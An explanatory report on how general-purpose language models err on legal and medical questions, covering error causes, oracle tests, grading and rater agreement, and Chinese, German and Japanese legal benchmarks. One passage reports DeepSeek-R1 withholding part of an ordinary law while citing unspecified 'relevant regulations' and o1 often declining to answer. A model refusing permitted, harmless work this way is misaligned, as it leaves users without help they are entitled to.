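# General-purpose language models on legal and medical questions: their errors and how reliably they can be measured

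## What counts as a knowledge gap, and how answers are graded

A general-purpose language model is a program that a developer trains on broad text and sells for all uses, from writing code to explaining a blood test. The best-known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). In the United States, 24% of adults have used AI to answer a legal question, and 46% of consumers would consult AI before contacting a lawyer, according to Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026). Lawyers and physicians who check such answers find errors, and the same error can have different causes.

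A specialist tool is a model or product adapted to one field, either by further training on the field's texts or by access to a professional database. *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods. Further training changes the model's parameters, the numerical values that hold what it has learned. The model can then answer quickly, but it needs more training whenever the law or treatment guidelines change, and new material can displace old. A database is easy to update and does not change the parameters, but the answers depend on how well the search works. The line between general and specialist models is not sharp, since OpenAI also gives the general models behind ChatGPT dedicated training for health conversations.

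Retrieval means fetching documents and giving them to the model before it answers. In closed-book answering, the model uses only its parameters, with no documents or search. Consumer chatbots can do either, so a closed-book score describes only one of the ways people use them.

### Four causes of a wrong answer

*Lawyer LLaMA* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in Chinese law that is simple enough to examine in detail. The experiment started from Chinese-LLaMA, a version of Meta's open LLaMA model with further training on general Chinese text. Chinese-LLaMA was a small early model, so its mistakes don't indicate what a late-2026 system gets wrong.

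When asked for the legal age of marriage in China, Chinese-LLaMA gave 21 for women, but Article 1047 of the Civil Code sets the minimum at 20. For a question about divorce, Huang and colleagues put the relevant article into the prompt. Under that article, the husband could not start proceedings, but the model answered that the wife "does not have the capacity to initiate legal proceedings". It gave this answer without working through the facts.

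Huang and colleagues attribute the marriage-age answer to missing knowledge, meaning that the model has not stored the rule at all. That is plausible for a model trained on little Chinese law, but one wrong answer cannot establish it. The model could equally have answered 21 because of a recall failure, in which it has stored the rule but fails to retrieve it when asked.

An error by Lawyer LLaMA, the law-trained model that Huang and colleagues later built, is a better candidate for recall failure. The model's training text included the statutes themselves. When the researchers asked whether cousins may marry, it correctly answered no, but it cited the wrong article and added invented grounds to a real list of reasons why a marriage is void. With three relevant articles in the prompt, it answered correctly and invented nothing. Still, calling the error a recall failure assumes that the model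 had stored what it was trained on.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests storage directly. It counts a fact as stored if the model can supply it when shown the passage where the fact originally appeared. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, but could not recall 25–33% when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning. These percentages probably do not carry over to statutes or drug doses, because developers are especially likely to train on Wikipedia. The results still make recall failure a serious alternative to missing knowledge as an explanation whenever a current model gets a fact wrong.

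The divorce answer is an application failure, also called a reasoning failure, because the model was given the right rule but applied it wrongly to the case. Small models often seem not to use the supplied text at all. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), four small models received passages that contained the answer and still failed on 2,588 questions. Depending on the model, 61% to 100% of those failures had no meaningful overlap with the passage. Chinese-LLaMA apparently did use the article, since its answer repeated the restriction but swapped the spouses.

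A model can also give a wrong answer because the user left out a fact. *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026) describes a business owner who asks a chatbot whether a late shipment lets her cancel a supply contract. The chatbot may point her to the right paragraph of the agreement, but the advice could still mislead her if she had already emailed the supplier to say she would wait another week and didn't think to mention it. More legal knowledge would not help here, though a lawyer would have asked about the missing fact. Whoever designs the test decides whether the omission counts against the model. In the evaluation described in OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians counted it as a failure when a response did not seek context it needed.

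### The supplied-knowledge test

Researchers can partly separate these causes by asking a question twice, first closed-book and then with the correct text in the prompt. They often call the second run the oracle condition. If the text corrects the answer, the model could apply the rule once it had it, so the original error came from missing knowledge or recall failure. Separating those two requires formal methods that use more than two runs. If the error remains, the model more likely failed to apply the rule, provided that the question contained all the facts.

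Huang and colleagues ran a loose version of the oracle condition on their law-trained model. Among closed-book answers that mentioned any legal article, 64.8% contained invented ones. With three retrieved articles in the prompt, that share fell to 25.9%, and the share with a wrong title or article number fell from 60.2% to 14.8%. The remaining errors are hard to interpret because the search's top three results included only about 81% of the articles that legal professionals had marked as necessary. A true oracle condition avoids this problem by supplying all of them.

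In *GPBam*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 81 practice cases in German public law, at the level of the state examination. The models wrote a complete legal opinion for each case, once closed-book and once with the full text of the provisions that the reference solution cites. The supplied text covered 91% of those provisions. Every model improved with the text, but only by 2 to 6 points out of 100. On its face, this means that most of the lost points have little to do with access to the wording of the law.

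Two features of the study weaken that reading. First, the prompt that included statutes also warned that the selection was incomplete and partly irrelevant, and it left out three sentences of the original prompt. Second, the ranking of 32 models by how well they recited provisions from memory closely matched their ranking on closed-book essays, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean an identical order). Models that know the wording write better opinions, even though giving them the wording helps little. Perhaps stronger models are better at both tasks, and Zubaer and colleagues say their results do not show that knowledge causes the higher scores.

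In medicine the same comparison produced a much larger gain. For *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used published reports of unusual patients to write 639 questions about the next appropriate step. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly closed-book and up to 82% with retrieved case reports. In the closed-book run, general-purpose models did better overall than medical models, the best of which reached 42%. All the models still made errors when the prompt contained the report on which the question was based.

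Much of the gap between the German and the medical gains comes from what the researchers supplied. A statute gives a rule that the model still has to apply, whereas a case report describes what the doctors did, which is the expected answer. Lee and colleagues changed the patients' details and added unrelated conditions but kept the answers the same, so a model could gain a lot by finding the decisive sentence and repeating it. A correct answer cued this way does not show that the model would have reasoned correctly from the underlying medicine. A cue can be as small as the first token of an answer, a word or a piece of one, which is all that the method in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplies. The method compares correct openings with comparable wrong ones to see whether the model can finish a fact that it had failed to produce.

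The oracle condition also removes part of the task by giving the model the relevant provisions. In the German cases, the facts cite about four provisions on average, while the reference solution cites about 52, from a dozen statutes. Working out which law a case involves is a large part of what the examination tests. When Zubaer and colleagues had software search for the provisions instead, the best configuration found 24% of them, and no model's essays improved by more than 4.1 points. A good oracle score is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model would do when it has to find the law itself.

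### Ways of grading

All of these comparisons need a grade for each answer, and the choice of grading method affects which errors show up at all.

Multiple choice is the easiest format to grade and leaves no dispute over what the model answered, but a model can reach the right option by ruling out the others. In *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026), a model answered 92.7% of 300 three-option questions correctly closed-book and 94.3% with the correct article in front of it. We can learn almost nothing from these scores about whether the model could use the article, because it could eliminate two options without reading the article and had little room to improve. Free-text questions are harder. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a model that scores 86% on multiple choice may get fewer than half of its free-text answers right. The two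 formats still ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.94. Multiple choice is therefore a reasonable way to pick the better of two models, but its scores are a poor estimate of how often either will be right for a client.

In a recitation test, the model has to reproduce a named provision word for word. Zubaer and colleagues score the result with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. R is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the official text, P is its length divided by the length of the model's output, and the score is 2PR/(P + R). A correct paraphrase loses points, which is acceptable in a test of memory for wording, but the score should not be treated as a measure of legal understanding.

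A rubric is a list, written or checked by experts, of what an answer should contain or avoid. For the earlier question about cousins, a hypothetical rubric might award one point for the right conclusion and one for citing Article 1048, and deduct one for any made-up provision. Lawyer LLaMA's closed-book answer would score zero out of two on this rubric, but would have earned full marks if the question had been graded as a yes-or-no item.

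Human experts can mark an answer directly or compare it with another. Direct marks can differ widely. Zubaer and colleagues cite work in which many markers regraded the same law exam answers on a scale from 0 to 18, and the highest and lowest marks for an answer differed by 6.47 points on average. Comparison avoids the need for a common scale, but it shows only which answer experts prefer, and the preferred answer may still contain an error. In OpenAI's evaluation, a panel of physicians rated responses from the model GPT-5.5 Instant above those of other physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI.

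Expert grading is expensive, and 32 models writing 81 opinions each produce almost 2,600 long essays. Most large studies therefore use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, usually against a rubric or a reference solution. Zubaer and colleagues take the median of three judges from different developers, partly because a judge may favour its own output. Lee and colleagues used only GPT-5.2, which had also extracted the questions and reference answers and was the top-scoring candidate. Under its strict instructions, an answer that named the right procedure, but not as its main recommendation, counted as wrong. When models were given the source report, more than 40% of the errors of several leading models came from doing a different task from the one asked, for instance by adding extra interventions, though a physician might consider some of those answers cluttered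 rather than wrong.

### Agreement between raters and sampling error

Agreement between raters is how often, or how closely, two graders' verdicts on the same answer match. A raw percentage can overstate it because some matches happen by chance. Two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random would be expected to agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this: κ = (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two graders with the same 90% pass rates agreed on 93% of answers, κ would be 0.61.

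Lee and colleagues report 93% agreement between their model judge and internal medicine physicians on 100 answers. The physicians reviewed verdicts the judge had already given, which tends to produce more agreement than grading the answers blind. Health benchmarks include more thorough validation of model judges.

Any score from a limited set of questions also has sampling error, because another set of the same kind would have given a somewhat different result. For a proportion p measured on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving it takes four times as many questions. If a model answers 80% of 100 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 points, and the usual 95% range extends about twice that, or 8 points, on either side of the score.

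The increase from 56% to 82% on the 639 medical questions is far too large to be due to chance, since each figure is uncertain by at most 4 percentage points. The 1.6-point difference on the Polish questions could easily be due to chance.

The standard error formula accounts only for chance in which questions were selected. It leaves out grading mistakes and how strict the grader is, which can have much larger effects. In the law-examination benchmark *LEXam* (2025), Claude 4.5 Sonnet's answers to open questions scored 67.8 with one model judge, 71.3 with another, and 62.8 with an ensemble of three judges. The standard error reported for each score is about 0.4.

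## Reciting Chinese statutes from memory

Graders can check a recited statute against the official text, so recitation tests avoid most of the grading disputes that affect essays. Chinese legal benchmarks have included such tests since at least 2023. LawBench (2023) has 20 tasks that cover recalling, understanding and applying the law, and LexEval (2024) has 23 tasks and 14,150 questions, according to Lan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark*. But questions in both often leave out the date of the statute or cite it less precisely than a court would. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CLAW*, built a larger and more exact test to fix these problems.

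### How the test works

China's legal system suits a test of this kind because it relies mainly on written statutes. A judge normally identifies the provisions that govern the facts and then rules. Each provision has one official wording and is identified by its statute, version date, article and, in longer articles, paragraph and subparagraph. A tester can therefore mark a recitation without settling a legal question.

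Xu and colleagues collected 453 documents from China's national database of laws and kept only the statutes issued by presidential order. That left 306 statutes in 424 dated versions, which they split into 64,849 entries. The test therefore leaves out much of the law that practitioners use, such as State Council regulations and local rules.

Splitting the articles matters because one article can contain several rules. In the 2008 version of the Patent Law, the first paragraph of Article 20 requires a secrecy review before anyone applies abroad to patent an invention made in China. The fourth paragraph denies a Chinese patent to applicants who skipped the review. Citing only "Article 20" therefore doesn't show which rule is meant. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents (models that work in several steps and can use tools such as search), treats citing the right article but the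 wrong paragraph as a separate type of error.

CLAW has two recall tasks. In one, the model receives the text of an entry, along with the statute's name and year, and has to give the article, paragraph and subparagraph numbers. In the other, it receives the full citation and has to write out the text.

Scoring for the first task is nested, so a number counts only if every number above it is right. Suppose the correct answer is Article 12, paragraph 2, subparagraph 3 of an invented fisheries law. A model that answers Article 12, paragraph 2, subparagraph 1 gets credit for the article and the paragraph. If it answers Article 12, paragraph 1, subparagraph 3, it gets credit only for the article. If it answers Article 13, paragraph 2, subparagraph 3, it gets no credit, although only the article number is wrong. Over these three answers, article accuracy would be 67%, paragraph accuracy 33% and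 subparagraph accuracy zero.

### Results by model

Xu and colleagues tested ten general-purpose models from 2024 and early 2025, all now well behind the best models. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro found the right article most often, 58.8% of the time, followed by DeepSeek-V3 at 56.1%, DeepSeek-R1 at 55.8% and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-Max at 24.1%. All six American models did worse than Qwen-2.5-Max, and OpenAI's o1 came last.

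Chinese developers took the top four places, but Qwen, in fourth, scored less than half as much as the three models above it, so a model's origin explains only part of the difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that how often the same legal text appeared in a model's training data may matter more than the model's size.

Averaged over the ten models, paragraph accuracy was about a third of article accuracy. Some of this drop may come from how the answer key handles articles with only one paragraph. It leaves the paragraph field empty, so a model that writes "paragraph 1" would presumably be marked wrong. The drop also varied by model. DeepSeek-R1 was behind Doubao on articles but almost 5 points ahead on paragraphs.

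Doubao was also the best at writing out the text, with a ROUGE-L score of 0.555 (1 would be a perfect copy). GPT-4o seldom produced even short runs of the official wording, and scored 0.018 on BLEU, which counts such runs, while Doubao scored 0.451. The gap was much smaller on BERTScore, which uses another language model to compare the meanings of two texts. GPT-4o scored 0.592 and Doubao scored 0.808. Xu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o can paraphrase the gist of a provision. That may be right, but two unrelated provisions in the same legal style can also get a fairly high BERTScore, so GPT-4o's score is hard to interpret without a baseline.

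More recent models can recite far more, at least in German. Zubaer and colleagues asked 32 models for the 100 provisions that appear in the most German court decisions. Claude Opus 5 averaged 90 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, and the much older GPT-4o-mini averaged 16. Frequently cited provisions are easier to recite than a whole body of national law, so the 90 is not comparable with Doubao's 0.555. Still, CLAW's scores probably understate how well the best models of late 2026 could recite Chinese statutes.

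### What the errors look like

Xu and colleagues illustrate the errors with answers from DeepSeek-R1. They do not count how often each type occurred.

Many answers mixed the right text with text from elsewhere. When asked for Article 63 of the Road Traffic Safety Law, the model wrote out all of Article 62 first. Its answer for Article 45 of the Advertising Law began correctly and then continued with the fines from Article 64. An error in the Criminal Procedure Law could do more harm. After reciting Article 172 correctly, the model added a garbled version of a later rule on seized property, sending the property to the court instead of the state treasury.

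The model also returned text that was no longer in force. For a 2017 provision on judges' liability for taking bribes, it gave an older rule about asking a court to reconsider a decision. It sometimes invented provisions. Article 48 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law deals with foreigners with permanent residence, but the model produced a rule for travellers stranded by natural disasters, equipment failure or traffic accidents.

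DeepSeek-R1 made a recall error on Article 25 of the Administrative Litigation Law, which has four paragraphs. When asked for the second paragraph, it gave the second and third. When asked for the third, it gave the fourth, and when asked for the fourth, it answered correctly. The model had clearly stored the third paragraph, since it had recited it one question earlier, but it did not produce it when asked for it by number. Someone who tested only the third paragraph could easily have concluded that the model had not stored it. The invented Article 48 is harder to classify, because a model may invent a text whether or not it has stored the real one.

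Refusals are harder still to classify. DeepSeek-R1 declined to recite a December 2023 provision of the Company Law, citing a knowledge cutoff of October 2023. If that cutoff was correct, the refusal accurately reflected missing knowledge. But the model also declined to recite an April 2024 tariff law while giving its cutoff as July 2024, and it withheld part of a 2021 law on animal diseases, citing unspecified "relevant regulations". We can't tell from either of these two refusals whether the model had stored the text.

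CLAW scores all of these refusals as failures, the same as invented provisions. A model that got 55 of 100 provisions right and invented the other 45 would therefore rank above one that got 50 right and declined to answer the rest, though most lawyers would rather work with the second. o1 often responded that it could not give the answer, so its last place may partly reflect caution. Xu and colleagues plan to report refusal rates separately in future work.

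### Which version was in force

Courts generally apply the law that was in force when the events happened, so a model can err by using the wrong version of an article. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Article 74 of the Criminal Law, whose 2009 and 2023 versions lead to opposite conclusions about probation on the same facts. A model can also apply the wrong statute. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) has a category for answers that apply the contract rules of the Civil Code to a dispute still governed by the earlier Contract Law.

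Fan and colleagues had law students pick out provisions whose wording had changed substantially across 13 amendment versions between 2000 and 2025, then asked models to recite the text as it stood in a given year. Every model did better on versions from 2021–2022 than on older or newer ones. Fan and colleagues attribute this peak to when the models' training data ended. Another possible explanation is that the internet holds more copies of some versions than of others.

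*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on the dates of Chinese statutes rather than their wording. Each question gave the name of a statute and a date and asked which version was in force. Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on scored highest, at 60.6%, while GPT-5.4 scored 60.0% without reasoning and 58.6% with it. With 452 questions, the standard error is about 2.3 points, so these differences mean little.

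Reasoning helped much more when the model was given a version and only had to determine whether it was in force on the date. GPT-5.4 rose from 66.9% to 90.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 64.2% to 92.9%. Perhaps reasoning lets a model compare dates but cannot supply a version it fails to recall. The strictness of the first task may also contribute to the difference. The most common errors affected only the tag that identifies the version, and without reasoning GPT-5.4 omitted the tag more often than it gave a false one. An omission may mean that the model lacked information about the amendment, or that it failed to infer that the answer needed a tag.

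### Does recall predict legal reasoning?

Xu and colleagues argue that models that cannot reproduce the law accurately cannot be relied on to reason about it. To examine this link, they gave the same ten models 254 guiding cases, which China's Supreme People's Court publishes as references for other courts. Each prompt contained the background of a case and a question about its central dispute. Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, then compared each answer with the court's reasoning and rated it from 0 to 100, using a rubric that covered rigour, legal accuracy, structure, clarity and conciseness.

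| Model | Right article found | Case rating, judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Case rating, judged by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | below 24.1% | 84.8 | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.8% | 83.3 | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.1% | 80.1 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | below 24.1% | 78.5 | 80.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-Max | 24.1% | 76.8 | 79.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | below 24.1% | 76.0 | 77.3 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 58.8% | 71.5 | 75.4 |
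| Gemini 2.0 Flash | below 24.1% | 70.3 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o | below 24.1% | 65.8 | 71.0 |
| o1 | below 24.1% | 54.9 | 65.8 |

The case ratings should be treated with some caution. Three legal experts rated answers to 20 of the cases as a check on the model judges. The model ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with the experts' ratings, while the experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with each other. That is decent agreement on which answers were better, but a correlation does not show whether a judge is too generous overall. The two judges' scores for o1 differed by 11 points. Both judges were also among the models tested, and they ranked first and second. DeepSeek-R1 ranked Gemini above itself, which is evidence against simple self-preference, but both judges could still favour a style of answer that they share.

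The task may also be easier than it sounds. The sample prompt is about whether an "all risks" insurance policy covers a cargo of palm oil that disappeared after a shipowner and a charterer fell out over payment. The prompt includes the rulings of all three courts, ending with the Supreme People's Court's decision that the insurer had to pay, so the model only has to justify an outcome it has been given. Guiding cases are also public, so the official reasoning may have been in the models' training data.

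Across the ten models, the correlation between recall and case rating was 0.61 for articles and 0.70 for paragraphs. Xu and colleagues take the higher figure as a sign that precise recall improves reasoning, but ten models are too few to support that. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.9 for articles and from about 0.1 to 0.9 for paragraphs. Some models also don't fit the pattern. Doubao was the best at finding articles but came seventh on the cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on the cases although it found fewer than a quarter of the articles.

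Recitation and essay scores could also correlate because generally stronger models do better at both. When Zubaer and colleagues controlled for an index of general ability, their correlation between the two fell from 0.92 to 0.75, so recitation scores provide some information about essay scores beyond what general ability explains.

The labour law benchmark by Lan and colleagues is evidence against a strong link between reciting statutes and analysing cases. GPT-4o scored 0.17 on reciting 3,165 labour law provisions, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.42. When the prompt contained no statutes, GPT-4o scored 0.65 on case analysis and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.66. Tencent's Hunyuan-turbo recited better than either, at 0.66, but scored lower on the cases, at 0.59. An OpenAI model graded the case analyses and may have favoured GPT-4o, but such a bias would not explain why Hunyuan-turbo scored lower than DeepSeek-V3.

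Lan and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on labour law. Its recitation score rose from 0.19 to 0.56, but its score on the same case analysis task rose only from 0.56 to 0.59. The training also included case analyses, so even that small gain may not come from better recall.

Together, these results do not support the claim that weak recitation alone makes a model's legal analysis poor. A model may be able to state what a rule requires without reproducing its wording. It could still mislead a client by misquoting the rule, as DeepSeek-R1's version of the rule on seized property would.

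### False references in Japanese bar exam answers

A recitation prompt names the provision to recite, but in ordinary legal writing the model has to choose which sources to cite and then get them right. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) examined this in 189 answers by GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus to essay questions from the Japanese bar exams of 2021 to 2023. All three models were released in 2024 or 2025.

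A law school graduate checked every reference to a law or a precedent. A reference counted as a hallucination if its name or number did not match a real source, or if a quotation contradicted the original. By this definition, 295 of 441 references to precedents (66.9%) and 381 of 2,575 references to laws (14.8%) were hallucinations. Only one person did the checking, so there is no measure of agreement between raters, but the gap between precedents and laws is too large for a few disputed cases to explain. Such a gap would be expected if models remember best what they have seen most often, since a statute probably appears in far more documents than most judgments.

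The models answered each question in three ways: with no examples, with sample answers from earlier exams, and with both sample answers and the text of relevant statutes. The table shows the share of references to laws and precedents that were false, and the average mark out of 100 that law faculty experts gave.

| Model | False references: no examples | False references: samples | False references: samples and statutes | Mark: samples | Mark: samples and statutes |
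|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.7% | 30.8% | 22.8% | 29.4 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 11.5% | 10.2% | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.6% | 17.6% | 5.1% | 30.4 | 37.1 |

Adding the statutes lowered the share of false references for every model. For GPT-4o, the number of false references rose from 16 to 17, and the share fell only because it cited more sources. For o3, false references became much rarer but the mark rose by only about a point, so most of what the experts disliked had other causes. The experts criticized weak application of the law to the facts about as often with the statutes as without them.

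The high rate for o3 does not necessarily mean that it knew less law than GPT-4o. Without examples, o3 made about 32 references per answer and GPT-4o about 5, and a model that cites only the best-known provisions will make fewer mistakes. GPT-4o's answers also received the lowest marks of the three.

### Does recitation matter if the text can be looked up?

Like a lawyer, a chatbot with search arguably doesn't need to memorise statutes, but it does need to find the right version. Xu and colleagues tried the search functions on the Doubao and DeepSeek websites and describe two failures. In one, they asked DeepSeek-R1 for Article 82 of the Securities Law as of August 2014, which then banned the use of misappropriated public funds to trade securities. The model found a page from 1998, noted the date, and still used its text, a rule about takeover bids that had moved to Article 89 in 2005. The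 two examples show that such errors can happen, but they are too few to show how often.

Fan and colleagues found that search agents rarely put a date in their queries, and that web results often cut provisions short or mix them with commentary. To address this, they built a database of every historical version of 16 major statutes, labelled with the dates when each provision was in force. A small model trained to use the database beat the other systems on consistency with the date by 58% to 80%. Part of that lead may come from training on similar questions, but the result suggests that a well-organised database can compensate for much of a model's weak recall.

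Recall can still help identify which provisions to look up. In one of the German experiments, a model listed provisions from memory as relevant to a case, and software then fetched them by number. This method found 9.0% of the provisions cited in the reference solutions, compared with 3.5% for an ordinary search of the statute texts. For state law, the search did better, finding 4.3% compared with 3.3%, perhaps because the model's training data contained less state law.

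## Advising clients and researching cases under Chinese law

People who consult a lawyer usually describe what happened to them rather than ask about a specific article of law. They often leave out facts that decide the case, so the lawyer has to work out what to ask before looking up any law. Two Chinese benchmarks from 2026 test how well models handle this first consultation.

### Asking the right questions

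*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models available by January 2026 on 850 legal tasks: 750 case analyses, 60 first consultations in which the model plays a lawyer hearing a client's story, and 40 documents to draft. Thirty-nine practising lawyers and doctoral students, all of whom had passed China's bar exam, wrote the tasks by adapting real judgments and consultations. They deliberately put contradictions, misleading subplots and gaps in the clients' stories.

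In one story, a woman named Qiao says a trading company hired her in 2017 as the general manager's assistant and never paid her. She mentions the old friend who introduced her, the salary the manager promised and the customers she looked after. According to the experts' notes, the friend was her boyfriend, the customers belonged to a separate business of his, and the job did not exist. The company did not record her attendance, give her a badge or sign a contract. A lawyer who asked only how much pay she was owed would miss that she may never have been an employee.

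Without being able to talk to Qiao, the model writes a list of at least 25 questions, and a model judge compares the list with a rubric of about nine points per story. A question about a fact that decides the case, such as whether a particular person signed a loan agreement, earns three points. Questions about facts that affect the share of liability or the burden of proof earn two, and questions about details earn one. Vague, biased or harmful questions lose points. The score is the points earned divided by the points available.

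GPT-5.2 scored highest on consultation, at 79.6%, followed by GPT-5 at 78.7% and Qwen3-Max at 75.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.0% and the much older GPT-4o 47.9%. With only 60 stories, the gap between the top two could easily be due to chance. The choice of judge matters more, since Gemini 3 Pro, which graded the answers, had a correlation of 0.86 with human experts on consultation, while GPT-5.1, another candidate judge, reached only 0.47.

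These scores probably overstate the models' ability. The prompt includes instructions to look for concealed facts and suggests topics, such as police records, affairs and jointly signed loans. Someone who types a story into a chatbot gives no such instructions. A list of 25 questions also provides many chances to cover the nine points, but a real client might lose patience long before the end.

### A simulated client

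*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, June 2026) tests how models use a client's answers as well as which questions they ask. Models interview a simulated client and then write a memo of legal advice. The benchmark has 264 Chinese and 197 US cases, all based on published court opinions. A language model drafted each case, and 25 legal annotators corrected the drafts against the original opinions and wrote the rubrics.

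The annotators recorded each fact twice, once as the client believes it and once as the court saw it. In 69% of the 5,532 pairs, the court had corrected, narrowed or rejected the client's version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the client and is given only the client's version. It is instructed to reply in two or three sentences and to share a fact only when the lawyer asks about the topic. Each case runs four times, once each with a cooperative, dependent, withdrawn and adversarial client.

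The model being tested receives the client's opening statement and has up to ten turns to ask questions. A panel of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then compares the conversation and the memo with the court's findings and the rubrics. No panel member grades a model from its own developer.

### A settlement signed on leaving hospital

In one of the Chinese cases, the model has to find out the following facts. A factory worker named Huang was injured at work in July 2009. On 3 August, his employer applied for official recognition of the injury as work-related. On 4 August, Huang left hospital and signed a settlement for 4,000 yuan, in which he also gave up his right to that recognition and to a disability assessment. Including medical and other costs the employer had already covered, the total was 6,927.92 yuan. An assessment the following February found a grade-ten disability,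 for which the statutory benefits were much higher.

Huang's theory is that the agreement is invalid because the factory applied pressure, and that the factory must therefore pay the difference. The appeal court rejected the claim of invalidity but revoked the agreement as grossly unfair. Huang had signed it on the day of discharge, before any assessment and without knowing about the employer's application, for far less than the law provided. After the revocation, Huang still had to claim benefits separately, less the money already received.

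A lawyer needs the dates to reach that advice. The rubric awards points for asking when Huang signed and left hospital, who applied for recognition and when, and whether Huang knew. It also covers whether the one-year period for revoking the agreement has expired, since a client who argues only that the agreement is invalid could miss that deadline. A cooperative client supplies the dates when asked, but a withdrawn one offers fragments, such as that the boss paid some medical expenses, and the lawyer has to work out the order of events.

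Olmo-3-32B-Think, an open model that ranked 24th of 26, failed with the dependent version of Huang. Its memo treated the case as a question of invalidity and asked whether the employer had failed to report the injury, although the employer had applied for recognition the day before the signing. It also gave the settlement as 40,000 yuan. The memo earned no points for legal issues. Some of the failure came from poor questioning, since the model missed the sequence of 3 and 4 August. The inflated sum was a mistake in reporting the facts. Nobody repeated the question with the rule on gross unfairness in the prompt, so we cannot tell whether the model had stored that rule.

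### Scores in the interviews

The table gives results for seven of the 26 models on the Chinese cases. "Facts mentioned" is the share of the annotated facts that the memo discusses in any form. "Facts resolved" is the share that the memo treats as the court did. "Claims supported" is the share of the memo's factual claims and inferences that have a basis in the conversation or the case file.

| Model | Facts mentioned | Expected questions asked | Facts resolved | Legal issues addressed | Claims supported |
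|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.8% | 63.5% | 60.5% | 62.0% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.1% | 43.4% | 53.3% | 48.6% | 85.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83.7% | 45.6% | 53.7% | 46.2% | 89.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.4% | 41.4% | 54.3% | 39.2% | 92.2% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 81.5% | 51.1% | 48.2% | 36.9% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.4% | 32.2% | 40.8% | 20.1% | 83.3% |
| LegalOne-8B | 24.7% | 15.1% | 12.5% | 7.7% | 27.6% |

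GPT-5.5, from April 2026, led these seven models on every measure, but about a third of the facts in its memos differed from the court's view. Fabrication was a much smaller problem, since nearly all of its claims had a basis. LegalOne-8B, a small specialist model for law, came last, probably more because of its size than its specialisation.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the benchmark exposes a gap between legal reasoning from complete facts and legal reasoning after an interview. The scores are consistent with such a gap but do not measure it, because the main results include no run in which the model received all the facts at the start. Across the 26 models, information gathering and legal reasoning had a correlation of 0.94, but this could be because stronger models are better at both.

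Ten legal experts checked the judges on 422 rubric items. The panel of judges matched the experts' majority verdict on 95.5% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. That is good agreement, but the check covered only the scores for questions asked and legal issues addressed. The scores for facts resolved and claims supported have no comparable human check.

The court's opinion is also a demanding standard. In Huang's case, the trial court treated the settlement as voluntary and the appeal court later revoked it, so a model that reasoned like the trial court would have lost points. The results include no scores for human lawyers, so it is hard to know how far 62% is below what a competent professional would score.

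### How the advice goes wrong

Shi and colleagues reviewed 183 low-scoring consultation answers. Models often failed to connect events to their legal consequences, and they missed evidence that a lawyer would want before giving advice. GPT-5.2's follow-up questions tended to drift from the key facts, while Gemini 3 Pro had trouble with complex evidence. The review records which models made each type of error but not how often, so it doesn't show which type is most common.

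Some errors begin with the words clients use to describe their cases. People say someone "defrauded" them when the facts do not meet the criminal definition of fraud. Investors may say they were scammed when the offence that applies is illegal fundraising. A model that takes these words literally starts by researching the wrong legal category. In employment disputes, "performance pay", "year-end bonus" and "annual salary" can sound interchangeable to an employee but create different rights.

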